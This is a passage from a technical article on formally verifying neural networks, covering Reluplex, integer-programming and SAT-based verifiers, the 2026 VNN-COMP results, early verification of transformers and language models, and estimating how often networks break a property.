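| 4. Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
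| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 queries in about ten days of computing, proving 130 and refuting 36. Property 2 failed on 35 networks because they strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the property was stricter than necessary. The counterexample to property 8 was a real disagreement with the lookup table that the networks were meant to replace, but simulations had already revealed it. The proofs were more valuable than the refutations because no number of simulations could have provided them.

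Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower, so rounding errors could invalidate its proofs. It checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded 10^-6. Katz and colleagues say these checks increase confidence in the results but don't guarantee soundness.

They also tested local robustness at five points on one network. At one of these points, a proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and four hours for a radius of 0.1. They could prove global robustness only on small networks.

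Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, now handles the arithmetic in Picid, which also uses a modern SAT solver. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to every part of an image.

### What made integer programming faster

Tjeng and colleagues reported in 2017 that their MILP verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex on small digit classifiers. They also measured how much each part of their method contributed, using a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each row below is the full method with one change.

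| Version | Mean time per image |
|---|---|
| Full method, with Gurobi | 3.5 seconds |
| No interval arithmetic before the linear programs | 7.8 seconds |
| Bounds computed for all possible images, not just those near the test image | 58 seconds |
| One symmetric limit for each neuron | 4,598 seconds |
| Free solver Cbc in place of Gurobi | 19 seconds |
| Free solver GLPK in place of Gurobi | 36 seconds |

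Changing the solver made verification about 5 to 10 times slower, while loosening the bounds made it 16 to 1,300 times slower. The gap between solvers is probably wider than this, since GLPK timed out on almost 4 percent of the images. Still, tight bounds mattered more than the choice of solver on this network. Planet and Reluplex both used GLPK for linear programming, so some of Tjeng and colleagues' advantage over Reluplex may have come from using Gurobi.

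The solver settled every image in the test set for this classifier within a limit of 20 minutes per image. The whole test set took about 10 hours on 8 processors. An adversarial example, a slightly altered image that the network gets wrong, existed for 4.38 percent of the images, and the rest were provably robust. A standard attack, which follows the network's gradients towards a wrong answer, had found adversarial examples for only 4.11 percent.

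The attack missed more vulnerable images when larger changes were allowed. On a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.4, it succeeded on 39 percent of images, although 49 percent were vulnerable. An auditor who relied on the attack alone would have considerably overestimated the network's safety.

The largest network tested had 107,496 ReLUs and classified small colour photographs. The verifier timed out on only 0.31 percent of images, but the network misclassified 73 percent of the *unaltered* test images. Learning to resist small changes had made it much less accurate, and on average only about 1,900 of its ReLUs were unstable. For a digit classifier with just 500 ReLUs, the verifier timed out on 16 percent of images. The result for the largest network therefore doesn't show that the method could handle a useful network of that size.

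### Binarized networks

SAT solvers avoid rounding errors on binarized networks. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, by Nina Narodytska and colleagues, tested a digit classifier with four hidden layers, one of 200 neurons and three of 100. The classifier was 95.7 percent accurate on ordinary digits, but about 70 percent accurate on versions with rotated digits or photographic backgrounds. The average SAT formula had 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

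The team picked 200 correctly classified images from each version and allowed 300 seconds per query. When each pixel could change by one grey level, the SAT solver Glucose settled 180 queries on ordinary digits, while the integer programming solver SCIP settled 130. With photographic backgrounds, Glucose settled 191 and proved the network robust on 138. When pixels could change by five levels, it settled 104 and proved the network robust on only 3.

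The team also tried dividing the formula after the first layer. The solver finds values that the first layer could output, then checks whether the remaining layers could turn them into a wrong label. If they can't, it identifies which of those values rule out a wrong label, excludes every combination that contains them, and tries again. This method was faster on average on all three versions, but it settled fewer queries than plain SAT solving on ordinary digits.

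*Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2017) made the formulas smaller by removing duplicated counting. If two neurons in a layer have identical weights on 40 of their inputs, the formula can count only once how many of those inputs agree with the weights and use the result for both neurons. Finding the best way to share counts is NP-hard, so the paper used a fast approximate method.

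One experiment tested whether any image could make a traffic-sign network give high scores to two different signs, such as "stop" and "priority road". The time limit was 90 minutes. On a network with three layers of 1,000 neurons, the solver ran out of memory without sharing but answered in about 10 minutes with it. All four answers on this network were "sat", meaning that the solver found such an image each time. The largest network with a proved property had three layers of 500 neurons, and sharing increased the proof time there from 31 to 41 minutes.

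On that network, the solver found images that gave both signs scores of at least 40 percent of the maximum. It proved that no image could give both signs 95 percent, but timed out on a threshold of 60 percent. Cheng and colleagues suspect that 60 percent is close to the point where the answer changes, as Ehlers's margin of 35 must have been. If so, the queries needed to locate a network's safety margin precisely are the hardest for solvers.

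Researchers have since tried integer programming on binarized networks again, with better results. In *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) tested it on digit classifiers and an aircraft collision avoidance controller. They concluded that the shorter verification times might justify the difficulty of training such networks. More recent work, including *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025), adds certificates.

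### Training networks to be easier to verify

In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard changed both the networks and the solver. They allowed weights to be 0 as well as +1 or -1, and trained the networks to have many zeros. A zero weight removes an input from the neuron's count. For example, encoding "at least 51 of 100" with a sequential counter takes about 5,100 extra variables. If 80 of the weights are zero and the neuron still needs a majority, the condition becomes "at least 11 of 20", which takes about 220.

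Zeros help less if they are concentrated in a few layers, because the dense layers stay hard to verify. Jia and Rinard therefore balanced the zeros across layers. They also trained the networks to have low thresholds. They verified these networks hundreds to thousands of times faster than real-valued networks of the same design, and in most cases they could prove the answer correct and robust for a similar share of images.

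Tjeng and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy more directly on their difficult 500-neuron classifier. They set its smallest weights to zero without retraining. Removing 80 percent of the first layer's weights and 25 percent of the second's raised the error rate on unaltered images only from 4.18 to 4.22 percent and reduced time-outs from 16 to 3 percent. Removing 90 percent from the first layer reduced time-outs to below 1 percent but raised the error rate to 4.93 percent.

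It is unclear whether pruning also made the network less robust. Because of the time-outs, Tjeng and colleagues could only place the original network's rate of adversarial examples between 14 and 31 percent. After the heaviest pruning, the rate was between 18 and 19 percent.

A proof about a pruned network applies only to that network, so the developer has to deploy the pruned version to benefit from it.

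### Quantized networks

*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Mirco Giacobbe, Thomas Henzinger and Mathias Lechner, 2020) showed that rounding a network's weights to fit cheaper hardware can remove a robustness property that the real-valued original has, or add one that the original lacks. Using more bits doesn't reliably make the quantized network more robust.

A single neuron is enough to see why. Let y = 0.4 × x1 + 0.4 × x2, with inputs between 0 and 1, and let the property be y < 0.9. The largest output is 0.8, so the property holds. Different roundings of the weights give different answers:

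- to whole numbers: both weights become 0, and the property holds
- to quarters: both become 0.5, y reaches 1, and the property fails
- to eighths: both become 0.375, y reaches only 0.75, and the property holds again

The stricter property y < 0.78 fails for the original neuron but holds for the version rounded to eighths.

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner used an SMT solver on bit-vector formulas to check a quantized digit classifier exactly. They found that methods for real-valued networks often gave wrong conclusions about the quantized version, whether they reported robustness or attacks. An auditor therefore needs to verify the version that will run.

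### Limits of single-team experiments

Gurobi's results in these papers varied greatly with who set up the comparison. Katz and colleagues gave several solvers eight simple queries on two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Gurobi solved three, Yices and MathSAT two each, and CVC4 and Z3 none. But the Gurobi encoding bounded every neuron with the same very large constant, which makes the relaxation almost useless. Gurobi slightly outperformed Planet when given Planet's bounds, and far outperformed Reluplex when given Tjeng and colleagues' bounds. Its poor result in the first comparison was probably due more to the encoding than to integer programming.

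In their comparison, Tjeng and colleagues took Reluplex's running times from another team's paper instead of running Reluplex on their own machine. A difference in hardware is unlikely to explain a 100-fold difference in running time, but it makes the exact ratio unreliable.

All eight queries that Katz and colleagues used to compare solvers had counterexamples, so the comparison tested how well the solvers find counterexamples, not how well they prove that none exist. Average times can also mislead when they cover only solved queries. In Narodytska and colleagues' test on ordinary digits, SCIP averaged 32 seconds and Glucose 77, but SCIP solved 50 fewer queries.

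Teams that train their own networks can unintentionally produce ones that are unusually easy to verify. Tjeng and colleagues tested two networks with identical architectures, and one took almost forty times as long to verify as the other because they were trained differently. A fair comparison runs every tool on the same networks, queries and hardware, with the same time limits, and lets developers tune their own tools.

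## What shared benchmarks show about scale

The annual competition VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on the same networks, queries and hardware since 2020. In 2026 the winner solved 94 percent of the queries in the main track. But most of those queries involve networks with few inputs or allow the inputs to vary only slightly.

### How the competition works

A benchmark is a set of related queries, each with its own time limit. Its proposers supply the networks in ONNX, a common file format for trained models, and the properties in the VNN-LIB format. The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Each team chooses either a machine with 64 virtual processors or one with fewer processors and a GPU, a chip that performs many arithmetic operations in parallel. The top eight tools in 2026 all used a GPU.

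The time limits within a benchmark normally add up to at most six hours, which leaves just under two minutes for each of the 186 ACAS Xu queries.

A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a time-out or "unknown" scores nothing. A tool therefore gains from guessing only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. The organisers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, then add up the scores. A benchmark of 12 queries about controllers therefore counts as much as one of 1,080 queries about sentences.

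A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, which probably favours problems that many tools can attempt. Teams also propose benchmarks and choose their own tools' settings. The team behind the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues. The scores therefore reflect what developers can get out of their own tools, and an outside auditor might get worse results.

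### Bound propagation on a GPU

α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with branch and bound, which means splitting a hard problem into parts and bounding each part separately. On the example network, with the property y < 2.5, it would work like this:

1. Find limits on each neuron's sum. Here b1 and b2 both lie between -2 and 2.
2. Enclose each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation, f ≤ (b + 2)/2. The lower line is f ≥ α × b, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.
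3. Start at the output and substitute these lines backwards until only the inputs remain. This gives y ≤ (b1 + 2)/2 + (b2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2.
4. Take the largest value over the input region, which is 3. This is not below 2.5, so the bound doesn't prove the property.
5. Split on a neuron, or divide the input region, and repeat the process on each part.

The bound of 3 matches the linear program's earlier bound. In general, backward substitution can give a looser bound than a linear program, but it needs only multiplication and addition. A GPU can run it on many parts of the search tree at once.

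The Greek letters in the tool's name stand for numbers it adjusts to tighten the bounds. Suppose the property were y > -0.5, which needs a *lower* bound on y. With α = 1 for both neurons, y ≥ b1 + b2 = 2 × x1, which can be as low as -2. With α = 0, y ≥ 0, which proves the property. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the tool can search for good values by gradient ascent, much as training searches for good weights. The bound is still correct if the search stops early, though it may be loose.

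β lets the bound use the assumptions made in earlier splits. In the branch where f1 is active, f1 = b1 and f2 ≥ 0, so y ≥ x1 + x2. Over the whole input square this can be -2, but the branch also assumes b1 ≥ 0. Subtracting β × b1 from the right-hand side therefore leaves a valid lower bound for any β of zero or more. With β = 1 the bound becomes 0.

In 2025 the team added another step in *Clip-and-Verify*. The tool uses a failed bound to discard inputs that cannot be counterexamples, then recomputes the neurons' limits for the remaining inputs. In the example, y ≤ x1 + 2, so any input with y ≥ 2.5 must have x1 ≥ 0.5. On that quarter of the square, b1 and b2 lie between -0.5 and 2, and the upper line for each neuron tightens to f ≤ 0.8 × b + 0.4. Adding the two gives y ≤ 1.6 × x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This proves the property without splitting on any neuron.

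*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the team's estimate that clipping cut problem size and running time by more than half on one hard class of problems involving Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controller returns a system to a stable state.

The choice of split also affects the size of the search tree. A lookahead strategy tries several candidate splits and compares the resulting bounds before choosing one. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a general recipe for adding lookahead to any branch-and-bound verifier, and shows that FSB, one of the best existing rules, is a special case of this recipe.

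GPU memory limits the size of the networks that bound propagation can handle. If two consecutive layers have 100,000 neurons each, expressing every neuron in the second layer in terms of the first takes 10 billion coefficients. In single precision, these take up 40 gigabytes, while the GPUs that most teams used in 2026 have 24. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques from the training of large models to divide these coefficient matrices among several GPUs. This removes a memory limit, but it doesn't tighten loose bounds or reduce the number of splits.

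### What the winning method keeps from solvers

α,β-CROWN splits on whether neurons are active, as Reluplex did. It also uses cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that exclude impossible combinations without excluding any real behaviour of the network. The inequality f1 ≤ x2 + 1, which shortened the proof for the example network earlier, is one of these.

Other cutting planes come from the search. Suppose the tool finds that neurons 3 and 7 cannot both be active in a counterexample. If a3 and a7 are their 0-or-1 variables, then a3 + a7 ≤ 1 holds in every other branch, and the tool can add this inequality to its bound calculations. On smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also passes the MILP encoding to Gurobi after tightening each neuron's limits with bound propagation.

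NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, is closer to an SMT solver. Its SAT part chooses whether a neuron is active and works out which other choices follow. Bound propagation then checks whether a counterexample is still possible, as linear arithmetic does in an ordinary SMT solver. If none is, NeuralSAT records a clause that rules out the combination of choices responsible, as Planet did.

For neurons 3 and 7, the clause would be "3 is inactive or 7 is inactive". Whenever the search later assumes that neuron 3 is active, it can immediately set neuron 7 to inactive without computing any bounds. The cutting plane a3 + a7 ≤ 1 expresses the same fact. A SAT solver can chain many clauses together by logic alone, while the inequality can tighten a numerical bound even before the tool has decided whether either neuron is active.

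### The 2026 results

The regular track had 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks, each worth up to 100 points, so the highest possible score was 2,400. PyRAT comes from the French research institute CEA-List. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that looks for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries bound propagation without splitting.

| Tool | Place | Queries solved | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Score |
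|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 1,725.5 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 665.3 |

SuperSimple found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs. Simple attacks are therefore enough to find most of the violations in these benchmarks, and the more elaborate methods matter mainly for proving that a property holds.

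NeuralSAT proved more properties than PyRAT but scored lower, because penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples reduced its score to zero on two benchmarks. Without the penalties it would have come third. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about whether clause learning works better than cutting planes, especially as the tools differ in many other ways. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no tuning for individual benchmarks, which would help an auditor with an unfamiliar network.

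Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University describe Vibecheck as "vibe-coded", meaning that they had an AI system write the code. They built it over two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, several ways of representing sets of outputs, MILP solving and a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that they call "maybe new".

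It solved only 56 fewer queries than α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of published research, and it received no penalties in the regular track. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed a benchmark on the stability of a drone controller. Both tools solved all 80 of its queries, and no other tool solved more than 9. The team's role in proposing the benchmark therefore doesn't fully explain α,β-CROWN's lead over the other tools.

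Vibecheck suggests that writing a fast verifier now takes much less work than it used to, though someone else with the same AI system might not have been able to build it. Bak already had his own verifier, nnenum, and helps to organise the competition. Many of the benchmarks were also public from earlier years, so the agent had plenty of problems to test against. Whether people should trust such a tool's unsat answers is a separate question, and the organisers' long-term aim is to require proofs.

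### Reading the benchmark sizes

The next table gives network sizes and α,β-CROWN's results for some of the regular benchmarks. "Inputs" is the organisers' count of the input values that can vary.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP: sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| ViT: vision transformers | 68,000-76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
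| Traffic signs: binarized networks | 0.9-1.8 million | 2,700-12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100: photographs | 2.5-3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet: photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| TLLVerifyBench: lattice networks | 17,000-67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| cGAN: image generators | 0.5-68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| VGGNet16: photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

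Almost a third of all queries in the regular track come from safeNLP, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Without those queries, α,β-CROWN's success rate falls from 94 to 91 percent.

ACAS Xu shows how much verification has improved. Reluplex took about ten days of computing to settle 166 of 171 queries in 2017. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 queries within 116 seconds each, although on much better hardware.

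VGGNet16 is the largest image network in the competition, with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. But the proposers chose properties of very different difficulty. Some let all 150,528 input values of a photograph change, while others let only one pixel change. A pixel has three colour values, so a proof of a single-pixel property covers a region with at most three dimensions, however many weights the network has.

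The lattice networks show this more clearly. They have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero. Five tools solved all 32 queries, including SobolBox, which treats the network as a black box and samples its outputs. Its unsat answers aren't proofs, but they were right here because sampling can cover a square densely. The vision transformers have about a thousandth as many parameters as the largest lattice networks, yet α,β-CROWN timed out or stopped without an answer on more than a third of their queries.

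The size of the input region matters as well as its dimension. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a small camera movement changes what a network recognises in a room. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 queries on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and such small regions leave many neurons stable.

Relusplitter, another of the regular benchmarks, increases the number of *unstable* neurons without changing what the network computes. For example, a neuron whose sum b always lies between 1 and 3 is stable and outputs b. A developer can replace it with 2 + ReLU(b - 2) - ReLU(2 - b), which also equals b but uses two unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 Relusplitter queries, which include both original and altered networks, while SuperSimple solved 52.

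Some benchmarks are harder than a random sample of queries. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the proposers removed images that plain bound propagation could verify, so α,β-CROWN's success rates of 80 and 89 percent probably understate how it would do on ordinary test images. The benchmark of binarized traffic-sign networks had no such filter, and no tool proved any of its properties. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and left nine queries open.

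### Networks trained to be verifiable

In a larger test of complete verification, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with methods that make robustness easier to prove. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. An image counts towards certified accuracy if the classifier labels it correctly and α,β-CROWN proves that changing each colour value by up to ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, cannot alter the label.

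| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 401 |

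Only 5 percent of the 60,000 queries (2,994) timed out, but at 1,000 seconds each they used almost 35 days of computing time without producing an answer. Kaulen concludes that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck for research on provably robust networks.

Widening the first CIFAR-10 network made it slightly more accurate but more than doubled the time-outs, and certified accuracy fell by almost six points. Some of that fall may come from robust images that α,β-CROWN couldn't verify in time. α,β-CROWN timed out far less often at 8/255 than at 2/255, even though the region to check is larger. The networks trained for the larger changes were much less accurate, and that training probably also made them easier to verify.

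These are some of the best results for classifiers of this kind, and the inputs are photographs of only 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. Even so, the most accurate of the six networks mislabels about one unaltered image in seven.

### Transformers

Transformers are harder to verify than ReLU networks of the same size. Their attention layers multiply input-dependent quantities, and a product is harder to bound tightly with linear functions than a ReLU is. If p and q each lie between -1 and 1, the tightest linear upper bounds on p × q allow a value of 1 when p and q are both 0. Splitting the range of p or q reduces this error but never removes it, whereas a single split makes a ReLU exactly linear on each side.

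The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have two or three layers, three attention heads and 60 to 62 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The α,β-CROWN team made them unusually shallow and narrow, and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. Each colour value in an image could change by at most 1/255. The team also removed images that were easy to verify or for which an attack found a counterexample.

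α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties and Vibecheck 111. A tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200. Since the team had removed every image with a known counterexample, a false proof would probably have gone unpunished, so ACT's result is weak evidence that transformers of this size are now easy to verify. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the verification of transformers as still at a very early stage.

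### Language models

safeNLP is the closest that the competition's regular track comes to language models. Its properties concern questions such as whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding, and a small network classifies it. The verifier checks only the small network, on a box of embeddings that contains several rewordings of a sentence. A counterexample is therefore a point in that box, and it may not correspond to any sentence at all. Nor does a proof cover rewordings whose embeddings fall outside the box.

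Recent attempts to verify language models often use zonotopes. A zonotope represents a set of possible values as a centre plus combinations of shared variables, each between -1 and 1. In the example network, b1 = x1 + x2 and b2 = x1 - x2, and because a zonotope keeps the shared variables, the x2 terms cancel when b1 and b2 are added. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies language models with CORA, a tool that uses zonotopes. Linear layers transform a zonotope exactly, while other layers add an error term that covers the gap between the true function and a linear approximation. The method is sound but incomplete, so when the error terms grow too large, the tool can't determine whether the property holds.

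*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar method to the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. The property to check is that the model's most likely next token stays the same when a prompt's embedding changes by up to a given radius. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, which are the words and word fragments it reads and writes.

Tracking how the score of each of those tokens depends on the input would take too long, so the method does this directly only for the 20 most likely tokens and treats the others separately. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 40 percent of 50 samples. However, the method relies on a safety multiplier chosen by tuning, so a certified result is weaker than an unsat answer from a sound verifier. The work also tested BERT-tiny, a sentiment classifier with 4.4 million parameters.

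Replacing one word in a prompt usually changes its embedding by much more than 0.002. A region this small probably contains no other prompt that a user could type, so checking the property is a poor test of how GPT-2 responds to different wording. The property also covers only one token of output.

The NeuralSAT team has also started on larger models. Ladner and colleagues list among the team's recent work *ZonoGPT: Towards an Abstract Domain for Verifying Large GPT Models*, by Duong, Le and Nguyen (September 2026). An abstract domain is a way of representing sets of values, such as intervals or zonotopes. The word "towards" suggests that the paper is a first step.

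Frontier models are much larger than GPT-2. Most developers don't publish their models' sizes, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as this version of GPT-2. More memory and GPUs could close some of that gap, but the difference in what the properties cover is harder to close. The GPT-2 result concerns tiny changes around single prompts and one token of output, whereas an auditor of a frontier model would want properties that cover all the prompts users might write and answers thousands of tokens long. A bound that was just tight enough for one token would also have to stay tight as the model fed each token back in as input.

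## Counting how often a network breaks a property

A sat answer doesn't distinguish a network with one bad input from one with a billion. Almost every network has some adversarial example if the region is large enough, so a yes/no answer often carries little information. For example, Reluplex refuted property 2 on 35 ACAS Xu networks without showing which break it most often.

Suppose the example network's inputs, x1 and x2, can each only be -1, 0 or 1, and the property is y < 1. The three inputs with x1 = 1 give y = 2. Two more, with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 or -1, give y = 1, and the other four give y = 0. The network therefore breaks the property on 5 of 9 inputs, about 56 percent. If x1 and x2 can be any real numbers between -1 and 1, the violations cover 5/16 of the input square, or about 31 percent. So a violation rate means little without a statement of which inputs it covers and how likely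 each one is.

### Approximate counting with random XOR constraints

Because exact counting is so hard, many tools settle for an estimate. The most successful method uses an ordinary SAT solver to count a small random sample of the solutions:

1. Pick a random subset of the variables, including each with probability 1/2. Toss a coin, and require the number of true variables in the subset to be even or odd accordingly. This is an XOR constraint, and about half of the solutions satisfy it.
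2. Add more XOR constraints until few solutions remain. With m constraints, the solutions fall into 2^m roughly equal cells, and the formula describes one of them.
3. Count that cell with the SAT solver. Each time it finds a solution, add a clause that excludes it, until the solver answers unsat.
4. Multiply the count by 2^m.
5. Repeat with new random constraints and take the median.

If 10 constraints leave 37 solutions, for instance, the estimate is 37 × 1,024 = 37,888.

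The cells hold roughly equal numbers of solutions because each solution lands in the chosen cell with probability 1/2^m, independently of any other single solution. If a cell holds 100 solutions on average, the standard deviation of the count is therefore at most 10. By Chebyshev's inequality, the count differs from 100 by more than 44 with probability at most about 5 percent.

The full guarantee is that, for a chosen ε and δ, the estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 - δ. With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, a true count of 1,000 gives an estimate between 556 and 1,800 at least 80 percent of the time. Reducing δ requires more repetitions, and reducing ε requires more solutions in each cell. By the same calculation, ε = 0.1 needs about 24 times as many solutions per cell as ε = 0.8. The guarantee also assumes that the SAT solver is right when it reports that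 a cell has no more solutions.

### NPAQ

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* applies this method to binarized networks. Teodora Baluta and colleagues at the National University of Singapore built a tool, NPAQ, that translates a network and a property into a SAT formula and passes it to the approximate counter ApproxMC.

The evaluation of NPAQ used 84 trained networks with one to three hidden layers and between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. Some classified handwritten digits, shrunk to 10 by 10 black or white pixels. The others used 66 true/false features of a census record to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. NPAQ solved 1,025 of 1,056 formulas (97.1 percent) within 24 hours each on one processor core, with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. Networks of the largest of the four designs accounted for 27 of the 31 time-outs.

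For robustness, they took 30 test images and estimated how many altered versions each network misclassifies. The table gives the average share.

| Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Up to 2 pixels changed | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% |
| 50 + 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% |
| 100 + 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% |
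| 200 + 100 + 100 | 88% | 13.2% | 16.0% | 21.2% | 38.7% |

The most accurate network had the highest misclassification rate at five pixels, although NPAQ timed out on 17 of the 30 images in that test. The team also retrained the networks on adversarial examples, which should make them more robust. In 11 of 16 comparisons, the retrained network had more adversarial inputs than the original. But only one of the differences exceeded a factor of 1.8, so this is weak evidence that retraining made the networks less robust, even allowing for the averaging over 30 images.

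NPAQ wasn't necessary for these robustness counts. Changing up to two of 100 pixels gives only 5,051 images, and changing exactly five gives about 75 million. A computer can run networks this small on all of them and get an exact count.

The other two applications covered far more inputs. In a trojan attack, the attacker trains a network to output a chosen label whenever an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Attackers usually measure success on test images with the trigger added, whereas NPAQ estimated the share of all 2^96 possible images containing the trigger that receive the chosen label. One network gave that label on 78 percent of the test images but on only 0.19 percent of all possible images. Nearly all of the possible images are random noise, so the lower figure doesn't mean the attack would fail on real digits.

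To measure fairness, NPAQ estimated how often changing only a person's sex, race or marital status changes the predicted income. The prediction stayed the same for between 72 and 89 percent of possible records, depending on the network and the feature. Changing "female" to "male" raised the shallowest network's prediction on 9.1 percent of records and lowered it on 2.1 percent. The network with three hidden layers had the opposite bias, with the prediction rising on 5.8 percent of records and falling on 10.2 percent. These figures give equal weight to every combination of features, including combinations that no real person has.

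The fairness estimates were probably much more accurate than the guarantee requires. The shares that stayed the same, rose and fell should add up to 100 percent, and NPAQ's separate estimates of them added up to between 98 and 103 percent. Tightening ε from 0.8 to 0.1 on three of these formulas changed the estimates by less than 10 percent but took 11 to 26 times as long.

*Model Counting in the Wild* (Shaw and Meel, 2024) tested newer counters on 417 formulas from NPAQ, with a limit of one hour. ApproxMC solved 317. Among the exact counters, GPMC solved 249, D4 solved 165 and Ganak solved none. Choosing the best counter for each formula would have solved 329, only 12 more than ApproxMC alone.

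### Exact counts with decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram represents a formula as a graph. Each node tests one variable and has one branch for true and one for false, and every path ends at "yes" or "no". Branches that leave the same formula to evaluate share a node, which can make the graph much smaller than a list of solutions.

The binarized neuron that fires when at least two of three statements are true has four solutions. If the first statement is true, at least one of the other two must be, which can happen in three ways. If the first is false, both of the others must be true, which can happen in one way. A program can count the solutions of a much larger diagram the same way, working upwards and computing each node's count once from the nodes below it. For "at least 51 of 100", the diagram has only about 2,550 nodes.

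*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) builds such a diagram for each neuron and combines them into diagrams for the whole network. The combination step takes a lot of time and memory. On a network with 36 inputs, covering all possible inputs took three hours and 153 million nodes. A network with 64 inputs exceeded the eight-hour limit.

The method can handle larger networks when the input region is small. The tests covered eight networks with up to 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, using ten images for each and allowing up to r pixels to change. BDD4BNN finished every case up to r = 4, 75 of 80 at r = 5 and 48 of 80 at r = 6. For one network with 784 inputs, it took four minutes on average to count the misclassified images among about 3 × 10^14 possibilities, far too many to enumerate. The diagrams also show which wrong labels the network gives and how often.

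BDD4BNN was 5 to 1,340 times faster than NPAQ on the cases that both solved. It also provided a test of NPAQ's guarantee that its estimates are within a factor of 1.8 of the true count at least 80 percent of the time. Of 115 estimates, 89 (77 percent) were within that factor. This is three fewer than the guaranteed rate implies, a shortfall well within chance.

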